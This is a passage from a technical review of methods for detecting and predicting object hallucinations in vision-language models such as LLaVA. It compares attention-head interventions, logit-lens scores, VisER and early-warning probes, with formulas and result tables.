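The result can also depend on what replaces the visual input. Zhao and colleagues compared several replacements for all the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and used the results to reduce hallucinations. Zeros and a learned "no image" vector worked similarly well, while shuffled tokens and random noise were less useful. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model can still use partial visual information, which makes the contrast with the real image smaller.

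#### Putting the evidence back

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also ran a more direct causal test by restoring the evidence one head at a time. They used 50 photographs, each paired with a version from which an image generator had removed the object. They ran the model on both versions, inserted one head's output from the run with the object into the run without it, and measured how far the answer recovered.

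Their measure, the mediation fraction, uses perplexity, which is low when the correct answer is likely:

$$\mathrm{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{without object}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{without object}} - P_{\text{with object}}}$$

For a one-token answer, perplexity is one divided by the answer's probability. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.80 with the object and 0.20 without it, so the perplexities are 1.25 and 5. If restoring one head raises the probability to 0.25, the perplexity falls to 4 and the mediation fraction is (5 − 4)/(5 − 1.25), or about 0.27. A fraction of 1 would mean that restoring this head brought the perplexity all the way back to 1.25, and a negative fraction would mean that restoring it made the answer less likely.

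In the LLaVA models, most of the heads with an effect were in layers 11 to 16. In InternVL-3.5-8B, the strongest were in layers 16 to 22. Nearly all the other heads had fractions close to zero. Switching off the heads with the highest fractions made the model much worse at locating objects, while switching off the same number of heads with fractions near zero had only a slight effect.

This gives some reason to doubt the names of the two heads in the masking experiment. L31H16, the supposed visual-grounding head, is far outside the range of layers where restoring visual evidence had an effect, while L15H26, the supposed language head, is within it. The comparison is indirect, because Schaumlöffel and colleagues used yes-or-no questions and restored activity at prompt positions, not at an object word in a caption. L15H26 is also not necessarily one of the important heads just because its layer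 is in that range.

Studies of attention maps also point to the middle layers. In *SAGE*, Shukla and Kira (2026) compared attention with annotated object regions in 500 MSCOCO photographs. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and fell in later ones, where attention also became more spread out. *SAGE: Sink-Aware Guided Emphasis for Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Decoders* (2026), which describes a different method with the same name, found that early and late layers tend to attend to the same image regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers depends more on the prompt.

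L31H16 may still be a useful signal for detecting hallucinations. By layer 31, the hidden state at the object word already contains information added by earlier heads, so L31H16 could reflect whether the model detected the object even if the head did not help detect it.

#### Switching heads off

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) reports the closest causal test for hallucinated objects in captions. The researchers ranked the 1,024 attention heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B by how much less they attended to the image around hallucinated words than around words for objects that were present. They then switched off heads one at a time, including some outside their shortlist, and measured how the log probability of the hallucinated word changed. The 32 heads with the largest effects were spread over 19 layers.

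To check that these 32 heads mattered, Sandhu and colleagues trained a small add-on that could change only them. On 200 photographs, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 40% to 10%. The same training on 32 random heads from the same layers left the share at 40%. This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters. But the researchers made the final choice by switching heads off, so the result doesn't show that a drop in image attention is enough to identify these heads.

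The size of the effect is also uncertain. On a separate set of 400 photographs, training the selected heads reduced the share only from 37% to 26.5%. Average caption length fell from 61 to 28 words, which gave the model fewer opportunities to name an absent object.

In other experiments, some attention heads promoted hallucination and others suppressed it when the user's text was wrong. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, gave five models questions that assumed something false about the image, such as the presence of an absent object. They also ran a neutral question about the same image and copied the output of one head at a time from that run into the run with the false assumption. They could infer that the original head had promoted the hallucination if the false answer became less likely relative to the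 true one, and had suppressed it if the false answer became more likely.

Switching off the driving heads reduced the hallucination rate from 86% to 66% in LLaVA and from 29% to 23% in Qwen2.5-VL. Switching off the resisting heads raised the rate in all five models, while switching off random heads made little difference. The driving effect was spread over more heads than the resisting effect. On average, the top five heads accounted for 14% of the driving effect and 27% of the resisting effect.

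These opposing roles are causal, but they don't correspond to the opposing signs in the Intrinsic Grounding Signature. A driving head makes a false answer more likely, while a positive weight in the signature only means that more attention is associated with a higher predicted risk. The experiments also differ because Jiang and colleagues change the question and keep the image, while the masking experiment changes the image and keeps the text.

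*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test to counting. The prompt gives the wrong number of objects, and the researchers replace one head's output at every position with its average. They rank the heads by how often the replacement changes the answer from the number in the prompt to the number in the image. This again tests whether a head helps false text override the image, which may differ from adding an expected object to a caption unprompted.

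A whole head may be too large a unit for such labels, because it can pass on information from image tokens and from earlier words at the same time. Switching the head off removes both. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) estimates the effects of separate routes within each head. If L15H26 passes on both kinds of information, calling it a language head would describe only part of its role.

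Researchers have also intervened on features learned by sparse autoencoders instead of on heads. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a hidden state using a few active features from a much larger set, which are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. According to *Dr. No* (2026), an earlier method called SAVE reduces object hallucination by using features linked to visual information processing. For questions that the image doesn't support, *Dr. No* itself adjusts features associated with declining to answer. Changing a feature tests its effect on the output more directly than masking an object does, but it doesn't show that the feature responds to the evidence for any particular object.

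## Can the image's own representations confirm the object?

Attention weights show where information comes from, but not what it is about. A more direct check is whether any image token represents the named object. Some detectors do this by translating image tokens into words. Others measure how similar the image tokens are to the hidden state of the object's name.

### Translating image tokens into words

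A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, for models that process only text. It works because hidden states have the same length in every layer. The model normally multiplies only the last layer's hidden state by the output matrix $W_o$, but multiplying a hidden state from an earlier layer, such as layer 12, by the same matrix shows which words already score highest there.

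Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, applied the method to image tokens. (This is a different team from the one that developed SVAR.) To check for a toothbrush, they take an image token's hidden state after some layer, multiply it by $W_o$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, apply the softmax, and read off the probability of "toothbrush". They repeat this for every image token in every layer, which in LLaVA-1.5-7B gives 576 × 32, or 18,432 probabilities. Internal Confidence is the highest of them:

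$$c_o = \max_{\ell,\,i}\ \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_o h_i^{\ell}\right)_o$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of image token $i$ after layer $\ell$. If the object's name is split into several tokens, the researchers use the one with the highest probability.

In one of the researchers' examples, LLaVA described a man and a girl on a horse, with a dining table in the background. Internal Confidence was 96% for the horse, 30% for the girl and 2% for the dining table. They treat objects below 10% as hallucinated in LLaVA, so of these three they would flag only the table.

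It is a little surprising that this works, because models aren't trained to decode image tokens into the right words. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the words appear in the right places by mapping their probabilities and using the map to separate objects from the background in ImageNet photographs. The map classified 76% of pixels correctly, compared with 67% for a map of LLaVA's attention.

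On captions of 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, Internal Confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 for InstructBLIP and 0.68 for LLaVA, compared with 0.55 and 0.47 for the output probability of the object's name. The paper reports these gains as 50% and 45%, which are relative increases. On LLaVA, the baseline did worse than token probabilities usually do, perhaps because, like Internal Confidence, it used the most probable token in each name, and a token such as "brush" after "tooth" is probable with any image.

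LLaVA's image tokens come before all the text, so Internal Confidence depends only on the photograph and the word being checked. The generated prefix therefore can't influence the score, but the score also can't be used to tell a grounded mention from a lucky guess, since a visible toothbrush gets a high score either way.

The score also depends on how many names an object has. When Jiang and colleagues used it to classify individual patches, accuracy varied widely between categories. They suggest that a patch showing a person may decode to "skier", "doctor" or "girl", which leaves little probability for "person", while broccoli is nearly always "broccoli". The same competition between words makes output probabilities hard to interpret. With this score, a single threshold for all objects would wrongly flag many people as absent.

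### Comparing meanings in context

The logit lens compares each image token with a vector for the word that is the same in every sentence. *Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where a model wrongly answers "green" to a question about the hair of a person in a green jacket. Because the logit lens detects green in the image, the test counts the answer as supported.

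Their method, which later papers call Contextual Lens, replaces the fixed vector with the answer's own hidden state. It averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens in one layer to get $h_{\text{ans}}$, then finds the image token with the most similar hidden state:

$$\mathrm{CL} = \max_i\ \cos\left(h_{\text{ans}},\, h_i\right)$$

By the middle layers, the hidden state at "green" also carries information from the question, including the mention of hair, so a green jacket should match it less well. Averaging over tokens also helps with longer answers, such as "Melrose Ave." on a street sign.

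Phukan and colleagues tested the method on questions from HQH, a benchmark that groups visual errors by type. They used half of the 500 questions in each category to choose the layers and the other half for testing. The table gives average precision for Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Category | Chance | Logit lens | Output probability | Contextual Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
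| Text in images | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |
| Relations | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Attributes | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparisons | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Counting | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |

Contextual Lens beats the logit lens in every row, but on text and relations it is only about one point ahead of the output probability, which means little with 250 test questions. The results are weaker for a second model, InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B, where Contextual Lens improved on the logit lens by nine points for relations but by less than half a point for actions and text. On text, it was eight points behind the output probability. Counting is difficult for both methods because a patch that shows a car doesn't resemble the word "two".

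### The scene and the region

Object names are a simpler case than relations, but they have their own problem, which is that an absent object may still suit the scene. Park and Li distinguish global similarity, meaning how well the object fits the image as a whole, from local similarity, meaning how well it matches a specific region. GLSim combines the two. As Hasanebrahimi and colleagues implement it, the score is

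$$\mathrm{GLSim}(o) = \beta\cos(h_{\text{ctx}}, h_o) + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}_o}\cos(h_i, h_o)$$

Here $h_o$ is the hidden state of the object word, and $h_{\text{ctx}}$ is that of the last prompt token, which comes after the image and so can contain information from all of it. The set $\mathcal{K}_o$ contains the $K$ image tokens that give the object the highest probability under the logit lens. The logit lens is used only to select these tokens, and the score is determined by the similarity of the hidden states. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

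The errors from the start of this report show why both terms could help. A dining table suits a birthday party, so its global similarity is probably high, but no region should match it well. A leather motorcycle seat may match "handbag" locally, but a handbag is less typical of the scene. GLSim would have difficulty detecting an absent object that scores high on both terms, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom where make-up brushes stand in a cup.

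### Do the attended regions match the word?

GLSim and Internal Confidence search the whole image, so they may find support in a region that had little influence on the model's choice of word. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang and colleagues check only the regions that received the most attention. They focus on layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where object words attend more to the image than to the text, and where real and hallucinated objects receive similar amounts of attention.

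These regions decode differently for real and hallucinated objects. For a real suitcase, the attended image tokens decoded to "suit" and "lug", presumably the beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". For a hallucinated handbag, Wang and colleagues found that they decoded to "bottle", and for a hallucinated bicycle, to "truck" or "motor".

The consistency check takes the three image tokens that the object word attends to most and decodes each into its most likely word. It compares these words with the object's name using WordNet, a database of word meanings, so that "vehicle" can match "car". If none of the three matches, the check flags the object as hallucinated.

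On captions of 500 photographs, the consistency check had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.80. SVAR had 0.65 and 0.72, and Internal Confidence had 0.67 and 0.69. These results agree with other studies only if the test contained about as many hallucinated objects as present ones. If a fifth of the objects were hallucinated, as is usual for this model, SVAR's results would imply an AUROC of about 91, far above the 74 to 85 that other teams report. With equal numbers of hallucinated and present objects and normally distributed scores, the implied AUROCs are about 73 for SVAR, 74 for Internal Confidence and 87 for the consistency check.

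That would make the check one of the better detectors that don't need training. However, the researchers chose three image tokens because that number gave the best result in this same experiment. With one token, precision fell to 0.59 and recall rose to 0.85, while five tokens gave a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.67.

#### Two sources of error

Wang and colleagues also masked the attended patches and had the model describe the photograph again. About two thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared. They attribute these hallucinations to visual uncertainty, such as mistaking a round, ceramic-like area for a "bowl". The other third stayed in the description while attention moved to other regions, and the researchers attribute these to expectations about the scene. In those cases the attended regions often decoded correctly. For example, the model wrote "microwave" while attending to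 a region that decoded to "vent".

The share of visual errors is probably lower than two thirds, because masking part of a photograph can change the whole description. In one example from Wang and colleagues, masking removed the bottles from a description of a cat by a sink but added several toothbrushes. Masking an area of the same size elsewhere in the photograph would show how many objects disappear only because the model writes a new caption.

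### Separating evidence from expectation

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that most of these detectors suffer from source confounding, the problem that strong support for a word doesn't show where the support came from. Their detector, VisER, combines two scores designed to fail in different situations. It verifies each object without extra runs of the model.

#### Visual Evidence

Visual Evidence starts with GLSim's global term, the similarity between the object word and the last prompt token, which the researchers call compatibility. It then tests whether the image tokens support this particular object. Let $p_i(o)$ be the probability that image token $i$ gives to the object under the logit lens in one chosen layer. The method adds these probabilities over all image tokens and converts the total into a gate:

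$$M(o) = \sum_i p_i(o), \qquad g(o) = \sigma\left(\frac{M(o)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \mathrm{VE}(o) = \cos(h_{\text{ctx}}, h_o)\; g(o)$$

The scale $\tau$ is the average of $M$ on 100 separate photographs, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Since $M$ can't be negative and $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, the gate never drops below 0.5. An object with no support from any image token therefore keeps half of its compatibility score. With average support, the gate is 0.73.

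The difference is even smaller in practice. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the gate averaged 0.686 for present objects and 0.559 for hallucinated ones, so an average hallucinated object needs a compatibility score only 23% higher to get the same Visual Evidence as an average present one. The researchers chose this range so that the gate would adjust the compatibility score without suppressing it completely. Using $2g - 1$ instead would give zero to an object without any evidence, and this variant would be easy to test.

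Even so, the gate makes a large difference to detection. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, compatibility alone had an AUROC of 72.25, compared with 83.88 once the gate was added. On the 13B version, the gate added almost 15 points to a score of 65.15.

#### Visual Reliance

Visual Reliance compares support from the image with support from the generated prefix:

$$S_{\text{img}}(o) = \sum_i \frac{p_i(o)}{\sum_j p_j(o)}\; s(h_i, h_o), \qquad \mathrm{VR}(o) = \frac{S_{\text{img}}(o)}{S_{\text{img}}(o) + S_{\text{text}}(o)}$$

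The function $s$ is cosine similarity rescaled to between 0 and 1. $S_{\text{text}}$ is the average rescaled similarity between the object word and the ten most similar tokens in the prefix, or all the prefix tokens if there are fewer than ten. It uses the word vectors from before the first layer, so it measures whether the caption already contains related words. A longer prefix contains more candidates, which is one way the score may depend on a word's position (a later section tests this for several detectors).

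The final score is a weighted average, and a low value means a high risk of hallucination:

$$\mathrm{VisER}(o) = \alpha\,\mathrm{VE}(o) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{VR}(o)$$

In an example with invented numbers, a bathroom caption mentions a sink that is in the image and a toothbrush that is not. The toothbrush has a compatibility of 0.6 and the sink 0.5, so compatibility alone would rank them wrongly. The toothbrush's evidence $M$ is a tenth of $\tau$, and the sink's is twice $\tau$. Their gates are therefore 0.52 and 0.88, which gives a Visual Evidence of 0.31 for the toothbrush and 0.44 for the sink. The toothbrush has an image support of 0.55 and a text support of 0.70, so its Visual Reliance is 0.44. The sink has an image support of 0.75 and a text support of 0.60, so its Visual Reliance is 0.56. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the value the researchers use for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the final scores are 0.39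 for the toothbrush and 0.51 for the sink.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues present a case in which Visual Evidence alone might not be enough. A model mentioned toothbrushes in a bathroom that had none. Compatibility was high because toothbrushes suit bathrooms, and related objects in the picture could also have raised the gate, but Visual Reliance was low. By contrast, the "ski" in the skateboarding photograph had high Visual Reliance because of the poles and the person's movement, but low Visual Evidence because little in the image indicated a ski.

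The formula helps explain the ski. The weights in $S_{\text{img}}$ add up to one, so the total evidence cancels out. If every image token's probability for "ski" fell to a hundredth of its value, $S_{\text{img}}$ would stay the same. Visual Reliance therefore doesn't distinguish strong evidence from a faint resemblance, and VisER depends on the gate for that.

#### How well does it work?

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues ran all the detectors on the same captions of 500 MSCOCO photographs. VisER had the highest AUROC on all eight models.

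| Model | Internal Confidence | Contextual Lens | GLSim | VisER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.9 | 70.9 | 84.1 | 86.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 78.0 | 59.2 | 77.4 | 81.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 84.6 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 75.8 | 82.6 | 80.7 | 86.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.3 | 76.4 | 81.5 | 83.8 |
| InternVL3 | 66.6 | 77.2 | 67.2 | 82.5 |
| Shikra | 68.5 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.8 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 80.1 |

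On the four models in the main experiment, VisER averaged 84.89 and GLSim 81.26. On the other four, VisER averaged 81.66, and the best competitor, the prefix-based attention score PAS, averaged 77.42. On Pascal VOC photographs, VisER averaged 83.89 and GLSim 80.76 over the four main models.

Some of VisER's leads are small. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it is two points ahead of GLSim, and the standard error of each AUROC is about one point. On MiniGPT-4, SVAR reached 85.9, almost the same as VisER. The researchers set $\alpha$ between 0.20 and 0.50 depending on the model, but used the original papers' settings for the other methods where available. Choosing such settings well usually takes some labelled mentions, even if the detector needs no training.

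On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VisER's Visual Evidence component alone scored 83.88, about the same as GLSim, and Visual Reliance alone scored 78.22. Combining the two added just over two points to the Visual Evidence score, and nearly four on the 13B model. So most of VisER's performance comes from checking whether the object fits the scene and appears in the image tokens, while the comparison with the prefix accounts for its lead over GLSim. Raising the number of prefix tokens from two to ten improved the AUROC by less than a point.

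#### What remains without the photograph?

To test whether the scores depend on the image, the researchers replaced the photograph with a blank image or shuffled its patches. In a third test, they removed the prefix support. The table gives the resulting AUROCs.

| Model | Condition | Visual Evidence | Visual Reliance | VisER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | 83.88 | 78.22 | 86.17 |
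| | Shuffled patches | 74.34 | 74.44 | 77.99 |
| | Blank image | 67.74 | 70.86 | 71.38 |
| | No prefix support | 83.88 | 50.00 | 83.88 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Original | 80.01 | 77.78 | 83.82 |
| | Shuffled patches | 69.60 | 73.89 | 74.93 |
| | Blank image | 55.58 | 68.34 | 61.89 |
| | No prefix support | 80.01 | 50.00 | 80.01 |

VisER's scores depend on the image, but part of its performance on LLaVA-1.5-7B doesn't come from the visual input. With a blank image, its AUROC falls from 86.17 to 71.38, retaining 59% of its original margin above chance. On the 13B version, it retains 35%. The remaining signal could come from the caption, because the model wrote it with access to the photograph, and words such as "sink" and "mirror" indicate which other objects are likely to be present. It could also come from general differences between words, if the model often hallucinates some objects and rarely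 others.

Visual Reliance changes least, although it is meant to measure how much a mention relies on the image. It keeps 74% of its distance above chance on the 7B model and 66% on the 13B model, probably because $S_{\text{text}}$ comes entirely from the text and so doesn't change when the photograph does.

The result without prefix support follows from the formula for Visual Reliance, though Hasanebrahimi and colleagues take it as further evidence that Visual Reliance measures the balance between image and text. If $S_{\text{text}}$ is zero, Visual Reliance is about 1 for every mention, so it can't rank them and its AUROC has to be 50.

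### When the image tokens contain the error

All of these detectors depend on image tokens correctly representing the picture, but the tokens can be wrong. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) reports that removing about 1.5% of the image tokens, which would be about nine of the 576 in LLaVA-1.5, mitigates object hallucinations. If the token for a leather seat already decodes to "bag", Internal Confidence is high, the attended region matches the word and VisER's gate opens, so the detectors would confirm the mistake.

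In related work, Jiang and colleagues edited image tokens by subtracting each token's component in the direction that represents an object's name, multiplied by a constant. With the same settings, this removed 86% of the hallucinated objects from LLaVA's captions but only 7% of the correctly named ones. Hallucinated objects therefore seem to leave a weak trace in the image tokens that contributes to the mention, although the edit may have removed them by discouraging the word, whether or not the original trace had caused it. The constant was 3.5 for LLaVA, so the edit reversed the component and made it two and a half times as large instead of just erasing it.

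Both methods also have difficulty with names that span several tokens. Internal Confidence uses the most probable of a name's tokens, so if "hot dog" splits into "hot" and "dog", a photograph of a dog could confirm a hallucinated hot dog. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that tokens shared by several words add noise. VisER uses the first token, which works best overall. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, its AUROC was 86.17 with the first token, 85.06 with an average over all the tokens and 79.64 with the last. But the first token can still be ambiguous, since "dining" could begin either "dining table" or "dining chair".

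The logit lens also works poorly on some models. Wang and colleagues could decode meaningful words only from the last one or two layers of Qwen2-VL, and their consistency check had an F1 score of 0.70 on that model, compared with 0.79 on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Image tokens in the earlier layers may still represent the objects, but in a form that the output matrix can't decode. Contextual Lens doesn't need this decoding step, which may be why it beats Internal Confidence on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. Wang and colleagues suggest training a separate readout for the earlier layers.

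## How early in a phrase can an ungrounded mention be recognised?

Most of the detectors described so far score an object after the model has named it. An earlier warning could stop the model from writing a false name, but the detector would have less information to use. Suppose a model is describing a bathroom with a sink but no toothbrush, and its caption will include the phrase "next to the sink is a red toothbrush". If the vocabulary splits the last word into "tooth" and "brush", a detector gains new information at several points in the phrase.

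| Latest text the model has processed | New information | What a detector could estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, before any caption | Hidden states for the image and the prompt | Whether the response will contain an error |
| "next to the sink is a" | Attention and hidden states for the caption so far | Whether the next object is likely to be false |
| "red" | The probability of "tooth" | How well "tooth" fits the image and the text together |
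| "tooth" | Attention and hidden state for the first piece | Whether the image supports a word that begins with "tooth" |
| "brush" | Attention and hidden states for the whole name | Whether the image supports a toothbrush |

The experiments in this section use labels for correct and incorrect content, so they show how early a hallucinated mention becomes predictable. An object guessed correctly without grounding in the image is still labelled correct.

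### Before the caption begins

A VLM processes the image and the whole prompt before it generates anything. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict at this stage whether the response would contain a hallucination. They ran eight models on 10,000 image-question pairs from six benchmarks. GPT-4 labelled each response by comparing it with the reference answer, and agreed with the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of a sample of 200.

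Each probe used one of three inputs: the average of the image encoder's output vectors, the hidden state of the last image token, or the hidden state of the last question token. For the hidden states, the researchers tried five depths in the language model, from the first layer to the last. The table shows AUROCs on the held-out 20% of pairs, with hidden states taken from the last layer.

| Model | Image encoder | Last image token | Last question token |
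|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 0.674 | 0.596 | 0.935 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.683 | 0.687 | 0.919 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.915 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.903 |
| Phi4-VL-5.6B | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.903 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.724 | 0.689 | 0.901 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.896 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.683 | 0.703 | 0.614 |

Probing the last question token works best in every model except FastVLM. In LLaVA-Next, the probe's AUROC rises from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.85 a quarter of the way through the model and 0.90 halfway. At the thresholds with the best F1 score, the probes for the seven successful models caught 57% to 80% of the hallucinated responses, and 49% to 57% of their warnings were correct. These percentages are slightly optimistic because the thresholds were chosen on the same held-out data.

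About two thirds of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so the warning comes later than it seems. The probe reads the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, which already determines whether "yes" or "no" is more likely. This is like reading the state at "red" in a caption, just before the model generates "tooth". The probes may therefore rely largely on the same information as the answer's probability, which Kogilathota and colleagues didn't include as a baseline. Zhang's results on POPE questions showed that this probability can detect wrong answers well by itself.

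Average error rates also ranged from 6% to 47% across domains, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising the difficult domains. This isn't the whole explanation, because the AUROC was still about 0.86 within some domains, such as attribute recognition. It was only 0.46 on questions about video and the order of events, where the models were wrong most often. The paper labels its object and attribute categories inconsistently, so the average for questions about objects could be either 0.88 or 0.80. The image encoder's output contains nothing about the question, so the probe's AUROC of 0.79 on that output in Qwen2.5-VL probably means that some images are harder than others, or that the probe recognises which benchmark an image came from.

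Predicting perfectly whether a caption will contain errors wouldn't show which objects will be false. Suppose half of all captions contain errors, every caption names six objects, and each caption with errors has two false ones. A perfect predictor of caption errors would give all six objects in a caption the same risk. It would rank each false object above every object in the error-free captions and tie it with the real objects in captions with errors. Its AUROC on object mentions would be 0.80, about as high as that of many detectors in this report, even though it couldn't distinguish false objects from real ones in the same caption.

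Some information about particular objects exists before the caption begins. In LLaVA, Internal Confidence doesn't depend on the caption, so one could already calculate it for "toothbrush" and every other name on a list. This would give the risk that each name would be ungrounded if the model wrote it, but wouldn't predict which names the model will write.

### As the caption grows

As the model writes, its own caption becomes a growing part of the input. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, studied whether visual information fades as this happens. For captions of 500 MSCOCO photographs, they had GPT-4o identify words for visible content that the caption mentioned, words for visible content that it left out, and hallucinated words. At each generation step, they used the logit lens to rank every vocabulary token, with rank 1 as the most likely. They averaged the ranks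 over the last five layers and within the early, middle and late thirds of each caption.

Words for visible content became less likely as the captions went on, while hallucinated words became more likely. Li and colleagues suggest that expectations from language accumulate and dilute the visual information. But the order in which a caption mentions things could produce the same pattern. Once a caption has mentioned the sink, there is less need to repeat the word, so "sink" drops in rank even if the model still represents the sink well. Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in captions, so their words would rise in rank towards the end.

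Words for visible content that the caption never mentions are a fairer test, because the model hasn't already written them. These words stayed at a rank of around 5,000 in a vocabulary of 32,000, and the researchers conclude that the model may perceive more than it writes. This counts against a complete loss of visual information. But 5,000 may be a normal rank for any common noun, so words for objects in neither the picture nor the caption would have been a useful control.

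Dividing a caption into thirds is too coarse to show what happens between "sink" and "toothbrush", but the same method could be applied word by word. Li and colleagues found that words for objects, attributes and relations tend to rank highest just before the last layer, while the last layer favours words like "a". At "is", the second-to-last layer might therefore already favour "toothbrush" even though the model is about to write "a". Tracking a false object's rank at each word before it appears would show when the model starts to favour it.

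#### Comparing hidden states with and without the image

In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) ran LLaVA-1.5-7B twice on the same caption, once with the photograph and once without it. In their example, the predictions for many words were nearly the same in both runs. The photograph changed the predictions most at the start of the caption and in the first words of some later sentences. If this is typical, the photograph may influence how a sentence begins more than which object it ends with.

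They then trained a classifier to label each token of a caption as accurate or inaccurate, using captions of 2,000 photographs. Its input was the last layer's hidden state at step $t$, from the run with the image, from the run without it, or the difference between the two:

$$\Delta h_t = h_t^{\text{with image}} - h_t^{\text{without image}}$$

A difference of zero between the two hidden states means that the photograph has added nothing at this step beyond the caption's text. The table gives the results for inaccurate tokens.

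| Input to the classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state without the image | 0.668 | 0.610 | 0.638 |
| Hidden state with the image | 0.689 | 0.635 | 0.661 |
| Difference | 0.773 | 0.669 | 0.717 |

The difference works best, which supports the idea that image dependence helps to predict errors. But 27% of the tokens were inaccurate, so flagging every token would already give an F1 of 0.42. The classifier without the image closes 73% of the gap between that score and the best result. It still receives the caption, which the model wrote with access to the photograph, but Sun and colleagues think it probably learned that errors tend to come late.

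The labels are too coarse to show when an error begins. An automatic pipeline checks each named object with three object detectors. If the object seems absent, the pipeline marks its whole sentence as inaccurate, then changes the label back for any phrase that also contains a real object. Every word of "next to the sink is a red toothbrush" therefore counts as accurate, because the phrase contains a real sink. If the model had written "next to the sink, there is a red toothbrush", all the words after the comma would be labelled inaccurate. The classifier would then learn to flag "there", whether or not the model had begun to favour "toothbrush" by then.

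### In the words before the noun

*HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for warning signs in the text before a noun. It calculates five attention features for each token of the caption.

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Visual attention ratio | Total attention to the image, separately for each head in each layer |
| Prompt attention | Average attention to each token of the prompt |
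| Generated-text attention | Average attention to each token of the generated prefix |
| Text-visual ratio | Generated-text attention divided by average total attention to the image |
| Attention entropy | How evenly attention spreads over all available tokens, from 0 to 1 |

All except the visual attention ratio are averages over the $L$ layers and $H$ heads. If $\mathcal{G}_t$ is the generated prefix at step $t$, and $a_{t,j}^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention to position $j$, generated-text attention is

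$$A_t^{\text{gen}} = \frac{1}{LH\,|\mathcal{G}_t|}\sum_{\ell,h}\;\sum_{j\in\mathcal{G}_t} a_{t,j}^{(\ell,h)}$$

To get training data, the researchers had each model describe 5,000 MSCOCO photographs. Each noun gives one segment, running from the start of the caption to the token just before the noun. CHAIR labels the segment as hallucinated or normal. If our phrase opened the caption, "next to the" would be a normal segment because the sink is real, and "next to the sink is a red" would be a hallucinated one. The detector summarises the features over a segment by their average, their average over the last five tokens, their standard deviation, their trend and their maximum, and a small neural network computes a risk from these summaries.

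Hu and colleagues found that, before hallucinated nouns, the model attended less to the prompt and to each token of the prefix, and the text-visual ratio was lower. If language simply took over from the image, attention to the text should have risen. Attention was also more spread out, and these differences grew as the model approached the noun. Attention to the image was lower in the early layers before hallucinated nouns, but higher in the middle and deep layers. These results agree better with Zhang and colleagues, who found that hallucinated words depend less on the preceding token, than with PAS, which treats attention to the prefix as a warning sign.

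The detector had an AUROC of 91.3 on Qwen3-VL-8B and 90.5 on InternVL3.5-8B. Removing the visual attention ratio lowered these to 78.9 and 81.7, while removing any other single feature left both at about 88 or 89. A detector trained on one model and applied to the other reached only 80.0 on Qwen and 85.7 on InternVL, and wrongly flagged about a third of the normal segments. The warning signs therefore differ between models, even though similar information is available in both.

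The test contained equal numbers of hallucinated and normal segments, which makes the warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice. On Qwen, the detector caught 86% of the hallucinated segments and wrongly flagged 13% of the normal ones. In Qwen's ordinary captions, only about 14% of object mentions were hallucinated, so at these rates about half of the warnings would come before the mention of a real object.

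#### Could the length of the text explain the warning signs?

Generated-text attention is an average over the tokens in the prefix, so it can fall even when total attention to those tokens rises. Suppose one token gives 20% of its attention to the 20 caption tokens before it, and a later token gives 40% to the 80 before it. Total attention to the caption has doubled, but the average per token has halved, from 0.010 to 0.005. The text-visual ratio can fall for the same reason. Prompt attention isn't divided by the caption's length, but it may also fall as the caption grows, because the caption can draw attention away from the prompt.

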